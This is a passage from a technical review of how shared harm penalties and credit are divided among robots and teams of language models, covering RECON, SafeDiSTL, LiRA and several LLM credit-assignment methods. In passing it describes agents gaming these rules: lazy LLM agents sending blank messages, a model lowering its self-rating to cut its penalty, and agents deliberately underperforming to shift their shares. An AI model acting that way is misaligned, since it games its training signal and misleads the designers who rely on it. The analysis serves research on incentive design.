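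The H_max term keeps every score positive, but it also pulls the shares towards an equal split. This problem gets worse in large groups. If any of 100 robots could carry a large shelf, H_max would be 46.2. When three of them block the corridor, the formula assigns about 97% of the penalty to the 97 robots that played no part in the blockage.

RECON also gives robots too little incentive to reduce harm. If one of the three robots in the first example switches to a small shelf, the harm falls by 2.88, but the robot's own share falls by only about 1.2 (counting its present choice among its alternatives). That is roughly 43% of the reduction, compared with 25% under an equal split among the four.

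With a threshold harm, the rule can leave all the robots in a full corridor. Suppose again that any two of three robots cause a harm of 100 and that each gains 20 by using the corridor. With all three there, none could have prevented the harm by itself, so their scores are equal and each receives a penalty of 33.3. A robot that left would still receive a penalty of 20, because its score would be 50 and the other two would have scores of 100. Leaving would reduce its penalty by 13.3 but lose it the gain of 20, so it stays, whereas under Shapley shares it would leave.

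An owner could lower its total penalty by merging robots. In the example with four robots, two robots with large shelves receive a combined penalty of 7.24. If they count as a single agent, the penalty is 5.61. Like other rules based on the ability to prevent harm, RECON also gives owners a reason to make their robots less capable.

#### The RECON experiments

Rustagi and Saisubramanian simulated underwater robots that carry chemical samples past coral, kitchen robots that must keep food away from rubbish bins, and the warehouse robots. Each domain had five layouts and up to 100 robots. In the main comparison, the half of the robots with the most blame planned again. RECON consistently left less harm than a version of the difference rule and a version of the "considerate" reward from Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues.

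Shares calculated from the first set of plans don't account for harms that the new plans might cause. Rustagi and Saisubramanian therefore trained a model to predict each robot's share in other situations. The best version also learned from the alternatives that RECON had evaluated when assigning blame. The table gives the average time in minutes to solve problems with 100 robots.

| Domain | Considerate reward | Difference rule | RECON | RECON with the prediction model |
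| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Underwater | 1.1 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| Kitchen | 121.3 | 174.4 | 205.1 | 288 |
| Warehouse | 9.1 | 10.0 | 12.4 | 19.0 |

RECON easily passes the computation test, since it needs to evaluate the harm once for each alternative of each robot, and its running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of robots.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian also ran two real robots in an indoor course whose layout made some harm unavoidable. Robots that ignored side effects spent 40.3% of their time in harmful states, compared with 38.9% under the difference rule, 46.8% under the considerate reward and 10.3% under RECON with the prediction model.

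The gap between 38.9% and 10.3% is weaker evidence against the difference rule than it looks, because the two methods used different baselines. RECON measures each robot against the lowest harm it could have caused, whereas the altered difference rule subtracts the highest. Under the difference rule, a robot that is already doing the most harmful thing it can gets a penalty of zero if the list of alternatives includes its current action. In theory this baseline still gives the correct incentive, because less harmful choices earn a reward. But a robot whose shares come only from its first plan may never see those rewards, and then it has no reason to change. This may explain why the difference rule did hardly better than no penalty. Only RECON had the prediction model in this test, so we also can't tell how much of the improvement came from the dividing rule.

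### Charging by influence

When three robots push a heavy package into an obstacle, it is hard to tell which one caused the collision. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) divides the penalty among the robots according to how strongly each one's actions affected the result.

The designer writes the safety rule as a formula that gives a margin, such as the distance between the package and the nearest obstacle minus the required clearance. The harm of a whole run is its worst violation, so a penalty arises only when the violation exceeds its previous maximum. If the package is too close by 1 cm, then 3, then 2, then 4, the penalties are 1, 2, 0 and 1, which add up to 4.

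A simulator then differentiates the margin for the whole run with respect to every action. Let z_i be the size of this derivative for agent i's action at a given moment, and let Δ be the penalty at that moment. Agent i's share is

x_i = n × Δ × z_i / (z_1 + … + z_n).

Because of the factor n, the average of the shares equals the penalty Δ, and their sum is nΔ. If all the agents have the same influence, each bears the whole of Δ, so "uniform" weights in this method amount to full charge.

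Charging each agent the full penalty gives correct marginal incentives, so any other weights give incorrect ones. With fixed weights, three robots with influences of 3, 2 and 1 bear 1.5, 1 and 0.5 times their marginal harm. A robot's actions can also change the weights, so it could lower its share by lowering its influence, for example by letting go of the package and leaving the others to hit the obstacle. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that preserving the total cost doesn't make the learning signal an unbiased estimate of the original one.

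#### Steering away from harm

The formula uses only the size of an agent's influence and discards its direction. Suppose robot 1 pushes a package away from an obstacle with force p_1 while robot 2 pushes it towards the obstacle with force p_2, and the violation is

5 + p_2 − 2p_1.

The derivatives are −2 and 1, so their absolute values are 2 and 1. If both forces are 2, the violation is 3. Robot 1 bears a penalty of 2 × 3 × 2/3 = 4, and robot 2 bears 2. Robot 1 steers away from the harm but receives twice the penalty of robot 2, which causes it. Under the difference rule with absence as the baseline, robot 1 would receive a reward of 4, because the violation would have been 7 without its push.

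The robots can still learn the right behaviour here. Robot 1 lowers its penalty by pushing harder, which reduces the violation, and robot 2 lowers its penalty by pushing less. But robot 1 bears 4/3 of its marginal harm and robot 2 only 2/3, so robot 2, which needs to change, has the weaker incentive. These shares would be hard to defend as fines. Zheng and colleagues list the missing direction as a limitation and suggest including it in future work.

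#### Transport, navigation and traffic

Zheng and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, with six training runs for each condition. In the first task, three robots push a package past one, two or three obstacles. In the second, four agents move through two gaps to a shared destination and must stay close enough together to communicate. A run is a safe success if the group reaches its goal without breaking the safety rule. The table compares the method with MAPPO, a standard algorithm for training several agents, here using only the task reward, and with MAPPO-L, a version that adds a penalty for the shared cost.

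| Safe success | MAPPO | MAPPO-L | Equal weights, best of four versions | SafeDiSTL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Package, one obstacle | 8.8% | 7.0% | 5.6% | 35.6% |
| Package, two obstacles | 2.5% | 4.5% | 4.1% | 16.2% |
| Package, three obstacles | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 3.5% |
| Navigation | 0.8% | 32.8% | 12.0% | 43.9% |

MAPPO-L differs from SafeDiSTL in several ways, since it trains a separate network for each agent and counts the cost at every step. The equal-weights column is more informative because it includes a version that differs from SafeDiSTL only in its weights. With one obstacle, that version had a safe success rate of 0.2%. Adjusting the overall penalty in a different way raised this to 5.6%. In the 0.2% version, the package stayed clear of the obstacle in 74% of runs but reached the goal in only 0.5%. The robots apparently learned to avoid the penalty by hardly moving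 the package.

So the rule with the correct marginal incentive did much worse than one with an incorrect incentive. This fits the earlier finding that full charge gives each agent a noisy signal. But with three obstacles, the method kept the package clear in only 17% of runs, compared with 62% for the equal-weight version with the same penalty.

The result was different in the traffic task, where six agents control how many vehicles enter a city centre from the surrounding regions. The centre becomes congested above about 8,786 vehicles. The table gives results as a percentage of those under MAPPO, which ignores this limit.

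| Method | Completed trips | Time above the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SafeDiSTL | 71.4% | 0.3% |
| Equal weights, same cost | 78.6% | 0.5% |
| MAPPO-L | 42.5% | 0.9% |

Equal weights allowed more trips and were nearly as safe. Every vehicle that enters adds to the same total, whichever region it comes from, so the agents' effects all have the same direction and dividing the penalty by influence probably adds little. However, equal weights were sensitive to how the overall penalty was adjusted, and one alternative method left the centre as congested as under MAPPO.

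If the simulator can supply derivatives, computing the influence of every action takes only one backward pass through a run. Contact between objects can make these derivatives hard to obtain. Zheng and colleagues suggest estimating them by changing actions slightly and rerunning the simulation. For three robots with two force components each and 500 steps, changing each component separately would take 3,000 extra simulations per run.

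### Choosing shares to raise welfare

Suppose two delivery robots meet at a narrow corridor, and one has an urgent package. Either could wait, but the group loses less if the one without the urgent package waits. *Who Bears the Burden?* (Cao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce LiRA, a method that learns the shares that give the highest welfare, regardless of who causes the harm.

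In LiRA, agent i learns from the reward

r_i − n × λ × ρ_i × c,

where r_i is its task reward, c is the shared cost, λ is a common weight and ρ_i is the agent's share. The shares add up to 1. The weight λ adjusts during training to keep the total cost within a budget. If every share is 1/n, the factor n cancels and each agent faces the full penalty λc. LiRA's baseline of equal shares is therefore another form of full charge, even though "each agent receives an equal share" sounds like an equal split.

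#### When unequal shares can help

Full charge already gives correct marginal incentives, so it isn't obvious why unequal shares should do better. An example in the appendix to Cao and colleagues' paper helps explain why. Suppose two agents each want an activity level of 3, but their total can't exceed 2, so they have to cut 4 units between them. An agent that cuts k units loses k²/2, and LiRA's equilibrium divides the cuts in proportion to the shares.

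If both agents' losses count equally, equal shares are best. Each agent cuts 2 units, and the total loss is 4. If the designer counts agent 1's losses three times, equal shares give a weighted loss of 3 × 2 + 2 = 8. The best shares are now 1/4 for agent 1 and 3/4 for agent 2. Agent 1 cuts 1 unit and agent 2 cuts 3, for a weighted loss of 1.5 + 4.5 = 6. Total activity is 2 in both cases.

Unequal shares can also help when agents directly affect each other's task rewards, because charging each agent in full corrects only for the shared cost. In a second example, two agents face two separate limits. Giving agent 1 three quarters of the penalty for the first limit and one quarter for the second raises welfare from −0.5 to −0.375. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that changing the shares can change welfare while the cost stays at its budget. The proof assumes that costs are convex and that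 the agents settle at an equilibrium, but neural networks may not settle at one.

A third possibility is that the agents haven't finished learning, and LiRA adjusts the shares before they do. At regular intervals, it makes several copies of the current agents, trains each copy briefly and measures its welfare without the penalty. It uses these results to estimate how changing the shares would affect welfare, adjusts them and discards the copies. The real agents then continue training under the new shares.

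#### Results with 3 to 400 agents

Cao and colleagues tested LiRA on the energy use of three buildings, an inventory of 400 products, seven agents that harvest a common resource, and four simulated cars. They did three training runs for each task except the cars, for which they did six. The table gives average welfare and its standard deviation across runs.

| Task | Welfare, equal shares | Welfare, LiRA | Cost, equal shares | Cost, LiRA | Budget |
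| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buildings (thousands; cost in kWh) | −16.87 ± 3.04 | −14.51 ± 1.66 | 28.44 | 28.73 | 28.76 |
| Inventory (millions) | −596.31 ± 5.00 | −591.36 ± 4.48 | 21.51 | 21.30 | 20.35 |
| Harvest | 42.73 ± 12.22 | 50.27 ± 2.53 | 33.24 | 36.82 | 68 |
| Cars (cost in safety events per 1,000 steps) | 49.72 ± 22.20 | 64.26 ± 19.98 | 1.017 | 0.890 | 1.00 |

LiRA had the highest average welfare in every task, beating even a third method that learns a separate penalty weight for each agent. The gain for the cars was 29%, but results varied so much between runs that six runs are too few to be confident about its size. In the inventory task, every method exceeded the budget for rejected orders at one of two links between warehouses and stores, which is the link shown in the table. Every method stayed within budget at the other link.

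The harvest result is hard to attribute to the shares because the cost was only about half of the budget under every method. The weight λ falls whenever the cost is below the budget, and once it reaches zero the shares have no effect.

The building task shows how LiRA can improve welfare. In one matched pair of runs, buildings 1 and 2 were often colder than their occupants wanted. LiRA gave them shares of 0.395 and 0.387, and gave 0.218 to building 3, which tended to be too warm. All three buildings then used less cooling. Building 1 provided about 90% of the welfare gain because it became more comfortable while saving electricity.

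But a building that is too cold has a reason to use less cooling even without a penalty. LiRA seems to have made up for incomplete training here, and equal shares might have done as well with more training. The example with the urgent package is different because one robot has to give something up for the other.

The results also depend on LiRA's settings. Cao and colleagues changed one setting at a time in the building task, using the same three training runs.

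| Setting | Welfare (thousands) | Cost in kWh (budget 28.76) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal shares | −16.87 | 28.44 |
| LiRA, main setting (2 updates ahead, 8 copies, step size 0.05) | −14.51 | 28.73 |
| 3 updates ahead | −18.13 | 29.34 |
| 4 updates ahead | −19.03 | 31.52 |
| 4 copies | −16.02 | 28.91 |
| 12 copies | −16.68 | 29.12 |
| Step size 0.025 | −20.67 | 32.97 |
| Step size 0.10 | −15.78 | 32.75 |

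Three of the six alternatives did worse than equal shares, and all six exceeded the budget on average. The main setting performed best of the seven in the same runs that produced the headline result, so new runs might show a smaller gain.

LiRA fails the first test whenever the shares are unequal. Building 1 faced about 1.19 times the full penalty and building 3 about 0.65 times. If firms owned the agents, they could also manipulate the shares. LiRA lowers an agent's share when a larger share would greatly reduce the group's welfare, so a firm could gain by making its agent perform badly whenever the penalty rises.

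The method can handle 400 agents because it never has to calculate what harm would have occurred without a given agent. It needs extra training for the copies, which went through 16 updates for every 10 updates of the real agents in the building task, and 30 for every five in the inventory task.

### Credit in teams of language models

Teams of language models have a similar problem, because a correct or incorrect final answer doesn't show which model helped. None of the four studies below tested a penalty for a shared side effect. Three of them trained models to give correct answers, and the fourth is a proposal without experiments. Some of their rules assign negative credit to a model that makes the answer worse, which is the closest they come to dividing a penalty.

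*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* uses a "Thinker" model that writes out reasoning and a "Solver" model that reads it and answers. To calculate the Thinker's credit, the training program has the Solver answer the same question alone and subtracts that result from the team's. The Thinker gains credit if the Solver is right only with its help, loses credit if the Solver is right only when working alone, and gets none if the two results are the same. This is the difference rule with absence as the baseline, although the program then rescales the credit.

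Removing the Solver would leave no answer, so its reward depends partly on the team's result and partly on its own result when it works alone. The team's result counts for more when the Thinker has been helpful in the past. The method requires one extra answer from the Solver for each attempt.

The experiments compared this individual credit with a shared reward on sets of mathematics problems, using one training run per condition. With the main training algorithm, individual credit did better in 13 of 18 comparisons. On a set of 500 problems, it raised accuracy for all four models tested, by 1 to 2.2 percentage points. On a smaller set of competition problems, the changes ranged from a gain of 15 points to a loss of 12.5, which suggests the results are noisy. With another training algorithm, one model's accuracy on the 500 problems was 84.4% with individual credit, compared with 87.0% with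 the shared reward.

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) applies a similar rule, in a method called SHARP, to a planner that delegates parts of a question to workers with search tools. The paper describes the credit as based on the Shapley value, but the formula is the difference rule again, since it compares the result with and without one worker. This avoids testing every group, but redundant work again receives no credit. All agents also receive a shared reward for a correct answer and a reward for using their tools properly.

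The planner's individual credit is the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero. If the team fails because of one misleading worker, that worker gets a credit of −1 but the planner gets 0. The planner loses the shared reward for success but gets no further penalty for calling the worker. A designer who wanted to prevent side effects would have to include negative credits in the planner's average, because the planner decides which workers act.

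SHARP averaged 32.56 on four sets of research questions, compared with 30.81 for the best method without individual credit. On one of these sets, crediting only the planner raised accuracy from 47.0% to 47.6%, crediting only the workers raised it to 48.0%, and crediting both raised it to 50.8%. The proportion of worker calls that made the answer worse fell from 5.48% to 4.40%, and the proportion that helped rose from 11.03% to 12.96%, so more than 80% of calls still made no difference.

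#### Lazy agents

A shared reward can also lead one agent to stop contributing. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a team in which one model plans and another carries out the reasoning. After training with a shared reward, the second model often returned blank messages or copied the plan. The team's accuracy on a set of 500 problems fell from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after.

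Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training formula, which divides each conversation's learning signal by its number of turns. If a conversation with two turns and one with six both end in the right answer, each turn counts for 1/2 in the first and 1/6 in the second. Training therefore pushes the models toward short conversations, and an agent that contributes nothing helps keep them short.

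They removed this division and added a credit for influence, which measures how much hiding the current message changes the probability of the next one, averaged over messages with similar content. A further reward of +1 or −1 teaches the reasoning model when to discard its earlier work and start again.

With a model of 7 billion parameters, the team's average accuracy on seven sets of problems rose from 52.0% under the original method to 58.4% under the revised one. A single model trained alone reached 55.1%, higher than the team under the original method. Removing either the corrected formula or the influence credit lowered accuracy on all four sets used to check them. On one set of competition problems, accuracy fell from 62.5% to 55.0% without the corrected formula and to 52.5% without the influence credit.

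However, influence is a poor basis for dividing a harm penalty. A misleading message may have as much influence as a helpful one, the same problem as with the robot that pushes a package away from an obstacle. Dividing the penalty in proportion to influence would also give a lazy agent the smallest share, even if it could easily have warned the others.

#### Treating failure differently from success

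The paper on Thinkers and Solvers also tests a rule called SEPO, in which the models rate their own and each other's contributions. A correct answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, and the ratings shift each model's reward slightly up or down from that value. Suppose two models have weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on one attempt, and each model's weight averages 0.5 over several attempts at the question. They receive 1.02 and 0.98 if the answer is correct, and −1.02 and −0.98 if it is wrong, so the model with the larger contribution receives the larger penalty.

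This was the only tested rule that divided a fixed penalty for failure. It did better than the shared reward in some cases and worse in others. A model that expects the answer to be wrong can also manipulate the rule by giving itself a low rating, which reduces its penalty. The adjustment is small, which limits how much the model could gain this way.

In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) propose separate rules for success and failure. When the team succeeds, each agent receives its Shapley share of the score, and a judge divides that share among the agent's messages. When the team fails, the method looks for the first error, penalizes that step, and rewards later attempts to repair the error.

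The second rule addresses a problem in an existing method for single models, which treats every step after the first error as wrong. Suppose a database agent searches the wrong table, and an analyst notices and asks for a new search, but the team still fails. The existing method would penalize the analyst for trying to help. Under Yang and colleagues' proposal, the database agent gets the blame and the analyst gets credit for the attempt.

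Blaming the agent that made the first error could give poor incentives when a later agent could have prevented the harm more easily. Rewarding attempts at repair would help, but an agent might learn to make many useless attempts. The Shapley part requires rerunning the team with different members missing, so it would have to be estimated for large teams.
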